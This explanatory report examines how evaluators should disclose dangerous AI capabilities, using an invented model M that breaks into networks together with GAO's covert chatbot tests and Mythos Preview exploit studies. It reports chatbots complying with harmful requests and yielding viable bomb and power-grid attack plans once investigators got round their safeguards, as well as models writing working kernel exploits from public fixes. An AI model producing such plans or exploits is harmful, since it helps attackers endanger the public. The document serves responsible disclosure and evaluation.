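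A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability should publish more about its testing effort than an evaluator that reports one. It should state the token budget, the number of attempts, the types of technique, the skill of the testers and whether safeguards were on. A test with safeguards on supports a much weaker claim, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. The developer can give the test questions and any new techniques to a trusted body instead of publishing them. The case for secrecy about a proven capability is strongest before the problem is fixed, and after that the public could reasonably expect a fuller account.

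### Ten facts about M

The Forum wrote its tiers for biology, but the reasoning applies well enough to M's capability, which is network intrusion. The table sorts ten facts by who may see them before the developer repairs M.

| Fact | Tier | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| M was among the models that the evaluator tested for network intrusion | Public | The list includes every model tested and gives no results |
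| The evaluator let the models run commands | Public | Attackers would assume this anyway |
| One current model does far better than its published results suggest | Trusted networks | Other developers can recheck their models, and the fact reveals neither the model nor the method |
| M succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, in the version on general sale with safeguards on | Private: the developer and affected deployers | Deployers can't act without it, and no repair exists |
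| M succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts with the published settings | Private: the same recipients | On its own, it would mislead the public |
| When the developer expects to repair M | Private: the same recipients | It changes what a restriction is worth, and would tell attackers how long they have |
| How much effort the 9 successes took | Private: the same recipients | Deployers need it to judge the threat, but it could encourage attackers |
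| What the attack looks like in a log | Private: the developer | The developer can search its logs on behalf of all its customers |
| The method, with a record of one successful attack | Private: the developer | The developer needs it for the repair |
| The test network and the scoring rules | Private: the evaluator | The developer could train to them |

Six of the ten facts go to the developer and four to the software company, so marking a fact "private" means listing who may receive it. The institute would have to find those recipients itself. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement for sharing such findings but has piloted it only among its six member companies, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The institute could also rewrite some of the private facts so that more people can see them.

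The facts in different tiers also have to be safe to combine. If the evaluator had tested only M and announced that publicly, anyone in the trusted network could have identified M as the "current model" that had done so well. The public list therefore has to include other models.

It is better to hold back both the score of 1 in 20 and the higher score until the repair, and then publish them together. The Forum would normally make public a low score from published settings, but a deployer that saw only this one would think M safer than the institute knows it to be. If the institute added that it was withholding a higher score, it would direct attackers to M.

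The effort figure is the other hard case, because the Forum's compromise would allow the institute to publish the hours. Publication might discourage attackers if the work took specialists three months, but would attract them if it took one person an afternoon. If the institute published only the high figures, people would soon learn that silence meant a low one. It should therefore keep the figure from the public until M is repaired, whether it is high or low. The software company should have the figure immediately, because the company's action threshold depends on it.

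## Writing the report without the method

The institute owes the software company four private facts about M: the two scores, the effort behind the higher one and the date of the repair. Whatever it writes may be forwarded, stolen or left in an inbox. The institute also holds facts that it can't share in full but that the company could use in a weaker form, such as what the attack looks like in a log. Rewriting a sentence can often keep the part that a deployer needs, while deleting only the dangerous words would leave gaps in the text.

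### Six ways to rewrite a sensitive fact

The simplest technique is to describe a general class instead of a specific instance. The institute can write "products that let the model run commands" and leave out the particular tools the evaluator used. The company knows whether its agent runs commands, so it can act on this description. However, some deployers will restrict products that were never at risk.

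Naming the class of arrangement that worked also helps attackers. Suppose an attacker could try 200 arrangements of tools, only one of which works, and each takes two days to try. In random order, finding it would take 100.5 attempts on average, or 201 days. If the institute reveals that it belongs to a class of 20, the average falls to 10.5 attempts, or 21 days. The author can limit this damage by defining the class in terms of what deployers control. If the class is "agents that hold administrator passwords", the company can see what to take away, while an attacker learns little that he wouldn't have guessed.

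Instead of the steps, the author can also state how much effort the attack took, such as "two specialists, three weeks". This helps a deployer judge how many people could carry out the attack, without making it easy to work out the method. The author should give the time it took to find the method separately from the time it takes to repeat it, because a method that took three weeks to find but takes an hour to repeat is fairly safe while it stays secret and very dangerous once it leaks.

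If readers need to see what a task or an answer looked like, the author can invent a harmless one. To show how hard M's task was, the institute could describe tracing a misconfigured printer through several machines. But readers have to take the author's word that the two tasks are equally hard, and a filter built from invented requests may miss the real ones. Writing the example from scratch is safer than changing a few words of the original, because an expert may be able to recover the original.

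Pooling hides one model's result among others. Suppose the evaluator gave M and four other models 20 attempts each, and each of the others succeeded once. The pooled result is 13 successes in 100. Every deployer would read 13%, though the evaluator saw 45% for M and 5% for each of the others. M's result may not stay secret, either. If the other four developers publish their own scores, anyone can subtract their 4 successes from the 13 and recover M's 9.

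Pooling results does less damage when they are similar. In May 2024 AISI tested four models' safeguards against simple attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024), all four complied with harmful requests in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers made five attempts. Few deployers would have acted differently if they had known which model scored 90%.

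AISI also removed the names of the five models in its wider set of tests, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. This prevents both attackers and customers from using the results to tell which model is weakest or strongest. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, named the ten chatbots it tested with requests from users who seemed to be planning violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in every response, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Both a school and an attacker could use those figures to choose a chatbot.

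Delay is the only one of these techniques that eventually gives readers the original fact. It works well if a repair is coming, but badly if the model's weights are public. The author can set different dates for different readers, such as telling the software company now and the public after the repair. By the time the public hears, the developer can reply that the finding concerns an old model.

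### Two versions on one page

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they need to warn police about a planned attack without revealing that they have an informer. One solution is to write the report twice on the same page, separated by a "tear line". The full version goes above the line, and the version below gives the substance without the source or how the agency obtained the information. A recipient with clearance can detach the lower part and pass it on.

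A tear line has some advantages over blacking out words. Black bars show where the secrets are and roughly how long they are, and they interrupt sentences that the author wrote for people who could read the whole page. The text below a tear line is complete in itself. Its author knows all the facts, so they can choose each substitute to suit what it has to conceal. The releasable version is also ready at the same time as the full one, which matters when a deployer is losing money every week.

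The disadvantage is that readers cannot tell what is missing from a text that reads as complete. The author should therefore add a sentence saying what kind of material was left out and why, much as California requires when a developer redacts a published document. Short versions also tend to lose qualifications, so "may" above the line becomes "can" below it. To prevent this, the author can match every sentence below the line to an entry above it and check that the sentence claims no more than the entry supports.

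### What STREAM asks for

An author still has to decide which facts belong in the report. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological benchmarks lists 28 criteria in six categories. These cover the test's relevance to a threat, how the evaluators built and scored it, elicitation, the model's performance, the performance of people or other baselines, and how the developer interprets the results. McCaslin and colleagues also provide sample passages of exemplary reporting. They wrote the standard because many reports lacked the detail third parties need to vouch for an evaluation's quality.

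Baselines are easy to overlook, but readers need them to interpret a score. A model that scores 45% is far below human experts if they score 90%, but far above them if they score 10%. Evaluators can usually publish a baseline without revealing how they elicited the capability.

Developers would use STREAM to report publicly on their own models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national institutes, and argues that fuller public reports would let more experts suggest improvements to the tests. The software company needs to know whether to take the passwords away from its agent, and it could still be unsure after learning from a perfect STREAM report how good a test was.

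### A ten-field report on M

The middle column of this table is the report the software company would receive. The right-hand column lists the kinds of internal entries that stay above the tear line. The details are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | What the company reads | Internal entry it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | M can break into a simulated company network and reach a target that the testers chose | Record of each successful attempt |
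| What is affected | The version on general sale, in any product that lets M run commands | Exact settings, standing instructions and agent software |
| Result | M succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, against 1 of 20 with the developer's published settings | Score sheets and scoring rules |
| Safeguards | The developer's safeguards were on and did not prevent the 9 successes | Notes on how each safeguard responded |
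| Effort | Two security specialists with an ordinary paid account found the method in three weeks and spent 2,000 euros on usage. They could repeat it in a day | Working notes, including approaches that failed |
| Possible harm | Someone who misused your agent could enter your clients' networks, and the clients would bear part of the loss | List of the systems M reached and the weaknesses it used |
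| Chance to notice | Every successful attempt lasted at least two hours, so staff who watch the agent's commands would have time to step in | Search patterns for logs, which the developer holds |
| Repair | The developer has the method and expects to repair M in three months | Description of the fault and the repair plan |
| Limits | Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the evaluator has not tested your agent | Design of the test network |
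| What is missing | The method, which would help attackers until the repair, and the test network and scoring rules, which would let the developer train to the test. None of this would change the finding | List of redactions, each with its reason and expected release date |

If the institute can't fill a field, it should say so. If there is nothing in the report about a repair, a company can't tell whether the developer refused to make one or the institute forgot to ask.

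Rewriting can add useful information to the report, as in the "chance to notice" field. The log patterns go only to the developer because they would reveal too much about the attack. The minimum duration reveals much less, and the company can still learn from it that monitoring could work.

The company can now redo its calculation with p = 0.8, because it is still 80% sure that the institute is right and knows that the evaluator tested its version. Suppose the effort figure doesn't change the company's estimate of the risk. Over the three months until the repair, taking away the passwords would cost 700,000 euros and avert a loss of about 1 million euros if the capability is real. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1 million − 700,000 = 100,000 euros. Monitoring for three months would cost 50,000 euros, if the cost accrues evenly, and avert half the loss, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 500,000 − 50,000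 = 350,000 euros. The company should therefore monitor the agent rather than take away the passwords.

Without the repair date, the company would have planned for the whole year and taken away the passwords instead, expecting a gain of 2.2 million euros, against 1.4 million for monitoring.

The institute might still prefer the stronger measure. If a break-in would cost clients and strangers as much as it costs the company, the loss at stake over the three months doubles. Taking away the passwords would then be worth 900,000 euros to everyone combined, compared with 750,000 for monitoring. This is why the "possible harm" field mentions the clients. The company may owe them compensation, or may not want to explain afterwards why it ignored the warning.

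The same record can supply the shorter versions for trusted networks and for the public, each under its own tear line. The public version should also give the date when the results will follow.

### The US government's covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, faced similar choices after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated 16 October and came out on 18 November.

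GAO chose the four most used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It tested them that spring without telling the developers, randomly assigning two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Each chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. Each chatbot produced usable information in under 12 hours. All four suggested a method and specific locations, two gave an exact date and time, and one gave a season.

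GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. It modified some of the checks for safety and did not test every instruction. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists several errors in the chatbots' answers, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, described the two bomb plans as "free of hallucinations" in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. His description seems to conflict with the wrong date, since only the chatbots in the bomb scenario gave exact dates.

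Walsh also told Cybernews that GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all. In the end it published the findings and withheld the prompts, the specific methods and the platform behind each result, which it labelled A to D. It used most of the techniques described above:

- It described the ways around the safeguards as a class and kept the actual prompts secret.
- It gave the time taken in place of the steps.
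- It re-created one plan's timeline with redactions, modified an image that one chatbot had made, and simulated another's map of targets.
- According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), it left out where one plan placed the bomb, so that nobody could use the report as a blueprint.

Removing the chatbots' names did less harm than it might have, because all four failed. Any company that uses one of them knows that GAO got usable information out of it. The company doesn't know whether that information concerned bombs or the grid, but knowing would rarely change what it should do. If only one chatbot had failed, the same labels would have kept readers from learning which one, the most important fact in the report. Claude had discouraged users most consistently in the campaign group's study, but GAO's more persistent investigators still got past its safeguards.

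GAO's statement of effort is incomplete. GAO acknowledges that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, but "under 12 hours" is hard to interpret unless readers know how skilled the investigators were. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) adds that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. A beginner might have needed much longer, or might not have noticed the errors.

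### Which objections come from the secrecy

The companies were able to comment before publication, and several of their objections were unrelated to what GAO withheld. Anthropic, which makes Claude, pointed out that GAO had no baseline and so couldn't measure uplift, or how much the chatbot adds to what a person could do without it. GAO replied that a controlled comparison with internet searches would be useful, but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

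This reply is less convincing because GAO itself claimed a speed advantage. On its summary page, GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new" but adds that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. To support that claim, GAO could have given a second team the same task with only a search engine and published both times without revealing any prompts.

Anthropic also objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed, and accepted that the tests captured only one point in time. These limits also come from the design, since one success per chatbot can't show how often an attempt would work or which chatbot is the most dangerous.

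Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that GAO had used paid US accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. The results were out of date partly because of the time it took to publish, but a fuller description of the versions and accounts GAO used would have helped readers judge how far the results still apply.

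OpenAI's main objection was that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. This objection is partly about design and partly about secrecy. GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology and said that its purpose was to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. It also said that ChatGPT ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

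Because GAO withheld the transcripts, outside readers can't settle this. The re-created timeline and simulated map make it harder, since readers can't compare them with the originals. But GAO could have marked each detail as coming from the chatbot, an investigator or an outside source without revealing anything sensitive. The objection also affects the baseline, because if the investigators supplied the hardest parts of a plan, the chatbot added less than the finished plan suggests.

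Anthropic's letter contains the clearest objection to withholding the method. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the company asking GAO for any further detail it could share, to help the company reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. The need to keep prompts from the public is a good reason to publish less, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the company that has to fix the problem. The Frontier Model Forum and the Canadian institute would both let a developer see how someone exploited its model.

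OpenAI had enough detail to run its own check. It gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 responses, and said that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and said that Astra refused the prompts behind all three. GAO's report includes no independent verification of this.

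Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a replay is a fairly easy test to pass, because it sends the new model requests that someone wrote for the old one. A person who met a refusal could rephrase the request or try another approach. The replay is decent evidence that GAO's old requests would no longer work as well, but much weaker evidence about what an investigator could get from Astra in another 12 hours.

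The number of refusals can mislead in a similar way. FedScoop reports that Walsh, in a video interview produced by GAO, said an unnamed company had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. He replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. If each response independently has a 1% chance of giving away something dangerous, someone who sends 300 requests has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous response. GAO could have made these arguments easier to judge by publishing how many requests it sent to each chatbot and how many failed before the first success.

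## Stating how serious and how certain the finding is

A busy manager at the software company may read only the first line of the institute's report, so that line needs more than a label such as "high risk". The label could refer to how bad the harm would be, how often the model succeeds, what an attacker needs, or how sure the evaluator is. Readers can't tell which, and the right response depends on it.

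Suppose one attack works in 1 of 50 attempts and costs the victim 50 million euros when it works. Another works every time and costs 1 million. Both have an expected loss of 1 million euros per attempt, so a single scale based on expected loss would rank them equally. But the first attacker will usually fail dozens of times before getting in, which gives staff a chance to notice the attack by watching for repeated failures. This wouldn't help against the second attack, because it works on the first attempt.

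How many people could try an attack depends on the skill, time, money and access it requires. The evaluator's certainty describes the evidence rather than the attack. An evaluator can be very sure that an attack rarely works, or quite unsure how often an attack works when it has succeeded both times anyone tried it.

The evaluator shouldn't rate the severity for the deployer. The evaluator knows what the model reached in the test, but only the deployer knows what its passwords protect. A statement like "Someone could enter your clients' networks" is therefore more useful to the deployer than "severe".

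### What successes and failures show

A genuine success proves that a model can do the task in the tested set-up, but a failure shows only that the elicitation used didn't get it to. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview illustrate both points.

The industrial network that Mythos Preview failed to complete in April 2026 is called Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May. This doesn't prove that the April version could have completed it with better elicitation, because the model had changed. But a company that concluded in April that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial systems would have been wrong about the newer version a few weeks later.

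Successful tests have limits too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test in which the model was told to attack a network it could already access. Nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once given access, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. "At least" is the right phrase for a success because a better method might achieve more.

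An apparent success can also be false if the scoring is faulty or the testers supplied the hardest step themselves. Evaluators should therefore read the record of each success before reporting it.

### How to state effort without giving the steps

Readers can better interpret an evaluator's success or failure at eliciting a capability if they know how much effort went into the attempt. Hours, expertise and money are fairly easy to state. Access is harder to describe because evaluators often work with versions of the model that customers never see.

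*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing what a developer gives an outside evaluator. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers and the model's reasoning, with filters on or off, including from versions that haven't learned to refuse | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
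| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model on the evaluator's own data, change how it selects its next word, and see the probabilities behind that choice | Tool configurations and a detailed account of its test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and test the filters separately | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

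The levels help indicate how likely a test is to miss a capability. At AL1 the evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible requests, so the result depends heavily on which techniques the evaluator chooses. Training the model on custom data, which AL2 allows, can bring out behaviour that requests alone don't reveal. Methods that use the model's internal workings have found dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning missed. These results come from open models, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed one.

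The time evaluators have matters separately from their access. In three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, build software for the model to work in, or repeat tests that went wrong. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An evaluator with black-box access and one week doesn't even reach AL1, so a report should state the number of days next to the level. Charnock and colleagues also warn that different kinds of access don't seem to substitute for one another. A month of black-box testing may still miss a hidden flaw that white-box access would make easy to find.

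A failure to elicit a dangerous capability is more reassuring if the evaluator had deep access, but a success is more worrying if the evaluator needed little access, because more people could do the same. A success that required training the model matters much more to a deployer whose customers can train it than to one whose customers can only send requests. If the weights are public, anyone can work at something like AL3, so the distinction hardly matters.

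The evaluator of M used an ordinary paid account with the safeguards on, which is less access than AL1 provides. The scale therefore has no level for the most worrying kind of success, the kind any customer could achieve. Charnock and colleagues designed the scale to describe the access evaluators receive, and an intermediary that uses it for warnings should add a level zero for these cases.

If testers fail to elicit a capability, the statement might read: "Two specialists with black-box access spent five working days on this task and made ten attempts, each with up to 2.5 million tokens. None succeeded." This reveals no technique and, unlike "we found no evidence of this capability", makes clear that the model might well succeed for someone with more time.

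### How much ten attempts can show

Taking over AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and the newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled, because a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily produce either result.

A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved the result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of attempts. If p̂ is the observed share of successes, n the number of attempts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

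(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, Wilson's formula gives (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. Over many tests, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. If all ten attempts fail, the simpler formula found in many textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the attack never works. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 28%.

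| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Newer checkpoint, May: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| M with the published settings: 1 of 20 | 5% | 1–24% |
| M with the evaluator's method: 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |

The intervals for April and May overlap a great deal. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would split the 9 successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time, so these two results alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better at this network. The stronger evidence that it improved is Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. M's two results are much further apart. If the evaluator's method made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the method almost certainly mattered.

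Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Results of 45 and 60 out of 100, for example, have slightly overlapping intervals of 36–55% and 50–69%, but a standard test would find a difference at the usual 5% level. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that when intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better, which is sensible advice for scores as close as its example of 83 and 87 out of 100. Testing the difference directly is a more reliable way to find out whether a model has changed than checking for overlap.

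A deployer can conclude from AISI's two reports that both checkpoints can take over an undefended company network without help. The true success rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. Even at 11% per attempt, the bottom of April's interval, ten independent attempts would have a 69% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt may also do damage in a real network, since the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average in April. A deployer also needs to know which checkpoint it is running because, as AISI points out, a model's capabilities can jump without a new release.

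More attempts would narrow the interval, to 22–40% with 30 successes in 100. But it would still reflect only chance variation between repeated attempts at one network. The Canadian department wants intervals to indicate how a model would do on a different set of similar tasks, which no number of attempts at a single network can show. The interval also doesn't account for better elicitation or a larger token budget, either of which could raise Mythos Preview's success rate above the upper limit.

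### What readers understand by "likely"

Authors who don't want to print an interval often use words instead. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, recalls an official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". He thought the authors had a duty to decide how likely the attack was and then choose words that conveyed exactly that judgment.

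Readers interpret such phrases very differently. In an online quiz described in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each phrase and also said which of two phrases implied the higher probability. Their percentages varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as 40–50%. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" implied the higher probability. Readers agree more closely on some other words. In a smaller set of responses described in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of readers put "likely" between 65% and 75%.

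US intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary. Their Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the office that oversees them, ties seven terms to ranges:

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
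| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), tested whether readers understand these terms as intended. They showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. The second could click on a link to the full table, the third could hover over the word to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Participants then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the percentage the reports' writers meant.

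The researchers compared each participant's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two. Someone who answered 1–15% for "very unlikely" would score 10/19, or 53%. The average score was 32% with words alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the hovering text and 66% with brackets. The table helped little, partly because only 47% of those who could open it did. Participants' best estimates fell inside the official range 59% of the time with words alone and 82% with brackets.

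Wintle and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Budescu and colleagues, which used sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. The average overlap was 18.5% when readers had a link to a table and 33.6% when the numbers were in brackets in the sentence. The lower scores may be partly because the panel's definitions overlap, so that anything above 90% is both "likely" and "very likely". None of these participants were engineers reading a warning about their own product, who might have read more carefully. Still, a number in the sentence clearly works much better than a table of definitions in an appendix.

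Estimates varied more for negative words than for positive ones. Best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". An author who means that success has a 30% chance should therefore write "a 30% chance" rather than "unlikely".

Even readers who know the official ranges may find them too wide to act on. The software company's action threshold in the original calculation was one in four, which falls inside the range for "unlikely". If the company were told only that the danger is unlikely to be real, it would not know whether the probability was 22%, which is too low to justify restricting the agent, or 40%, which is high enough.

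The evaluator must also make clear what the probability refers to. "M is likely to break into a network" could mean that most attempts succeed, that M probably has the capability, or that someone will probably use M to do this this year. The evaluator has good evidence on the first two but hardly any on the third.

### Keeping probability apart from confidence

An ODNI directive requires analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. A forecaster might give a fair coin and a coin nobody has examined the same 50% chance of landing heads, but with high confidence for the fair coin and low confidence for the other. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids stating both likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely."

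Analysts must also give the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and where appropriate say what would change their minds. These causes are more useful to a deployer than the confidence level itself. If the institute has low confidence because nobody has tried M against a defended network, the company can judge how much that matters for its clients. The company needs other grounds for deciding whether to trust the institute.

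The institute might have started with a warning like this:

> M may pose a high risk of network intrusion under some conditions. Deployers should consider appropriate precautions.

With the facts already cleared for the company, it could write this instead:

> M took over a simulated company network in 9 of 20 attempts, and the 95% interval for its success rate on that network is 26–66%. The evaluator used the version you rent, with the developer's safeguards on. Two security specialists with an ordinary paid account found the method in three weeks and could repeat it in a day. Someone who misused your agent in this way could enter your clients' networks. We have high confidence that M can do this, because we have read the records of all nine successes. We have low confidence that the rate would hold for your clients, because nobody was defending the test network and nobody has tested your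 agent. The developer expects to repair M in three months. Until then, we recommend that staff watch the agent's commands. Every successful attempt lasted at least two hours, so they would have time to step in.

The interval is wide, but the company can decide without more tests because monitoring is the better choice at both ends. This assumes that the company's expected loss is proportional to M's success rate, which the earlier figures took to be 45%. If the true rate is 26%, three months of monitoring has an expected gain of about 180,000 euros, while taking away the passwords has an expected loss of about 240,000. If the rate is 66%, monitoring gains about 540,000 and taking away the passwords gains about 470,000.

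### The costs of overstating and hedging

Suppose the institute had written that M "usually" succeeds, and the company took this to mean 90% of the time. The loss at stake would appear to double. The company would then take away the passwords, expecting to gain 900,000 euros that way and only 750,000 by monitoring. At the rate the evaluator observed, the expected gain is 100,000 euros from taking away the passwords and 350,000 from monitoring, so the word "usually" would have cost the company an expected 250,000 euros. Anyone who saw a leaked copy would also have got the impression that M was a better tool for attackers than it is.

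Authors often overstate a finding by leaving out a condition. AISI states the conditions when it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed in four out of five attempts at a task that takes a human expert 16 minutes, if the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's set-up and the task resembles those in its test suite. Without the last condition, this becomes a claim about hacking in general. Leaving out the token limit would understate the danger, because the estimate would look like the most the model can do.

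Hedging goes wrong because readers fill in the missing probability themselves. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a CIA-published survey of the intelligence world, found that analysts most often took "may" to mean 50%. A manager at the software company who read it that way would set up monitoring. If the right figure is 80%, a manager who took "may" as standard institute wording and assumed 5% would do nothing and give up an expected gain of 350,000 euros.

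Officials have a reason to hedge, since nobody can prove a "may" wrong. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of error. The institute can follow that advice and still admit what it doesn't know if it ties each doubt to a particular fact. If it writes "nobody was defending the test network," the company learns which part of the finding to discount, whereas "under some conditions" casts doubt on all of it, including the nine successes the evaluator saw.

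## Testing whether the report gives the method away

The software company's report contains no instructions, but a reader might still work out the method from it. The people who wrote it can't easily judge this, because they already know the method. The institute can test it by giving the report to skilled people who don't know the method and seeing how much of it they can work out.

### How one phrase shortens the search

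If each of the 200 equally likely approaches in the earlier example took two hours to try instead of two days, an attacker would need 201 hours on average to find the one that works. A phrase in the report that left only 20 approaches would cut the average to 21 hours. An attacker who gives up after 40 hours has time to try 20 approaches, so the phrase would raise their chance of success from 10% to 100%.

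| What the attacker has read | Approaches left | Average search | Chance of success within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 200 | 201 hours | 10% |
| One phrase | 20 | 21 hours | 100% |
| Two phrases about unrelated features of the attack | 2 | 3 hours | 100% |

In the last row, each phrase rules out nine-tenths of the approaches the other leaves. An author who checked the phrases one at a time could easily underestimate what they reveal together. But a phrase reveals very little if attackers would have started with those 20 approaches anyway.

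Experiments with AI agents suggest which hints help most. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents had to find and exploit flaws in web applications. Telling them which pages had flaws raised their success rates by up to 22 percentage points. Also naming the type of flaw gave a smaller and less consistent further gain. An author should therefore be especially careful with phrases that show where to look.

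Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE builds a rival system for finding software flaws, ran a related test after Anthropic published some of Mythos Preview's discoveries. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes isolating the faulty code behind one discovery and asking eight cheaper models to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models in Fort's tests had very detailed context, including which code to look at. That is a good reason not to treat the cheaper models as Mythos Preview's equals, but the test also shows how much a weak model can do once someone tells it where to look.

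A report may circulate for years, and its later readers will have better models, so a hint that was fairly safe last year may not be safe now. *CyberGym* (2025) tested whether agents could trigger known flaws in software. With only the code, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of them. With a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words, it triggered about 9%. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given the same kind of description, passed 85.3% of the tasks, or 78.8% if only the intended flaw counts. GLM-5.3 always had the description in that run, so the result doesn't show how much the description helped.

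### Exploits built from public fixes

When a software company publishes a fix, it also shows attackers what was wrong. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write a working attack, or exploit, for each. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The two exploits they describe in detail started from only a public identifier for the flaw and a reference to the code change that fixed it. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

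The identifier and the reference would fit on one line and contain no instructions, but they were enough because the model could use them to find the flaw in public code. A report's length is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals. For each sentence, an author should ask what a capable model could find by combining it with public information.

The Linux flaws had been public for over a year, so the model might have remembered something about them, though Carlini and colleagues doubt it. Later tests make memory a less likely explanation. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used 21 Windows kernel flaws from after the models' training data ended. Given the old and fixed versions and Microsoft's public notices, Mythos Preview built eight full exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. It also built eight from 18 Firefox fixes.

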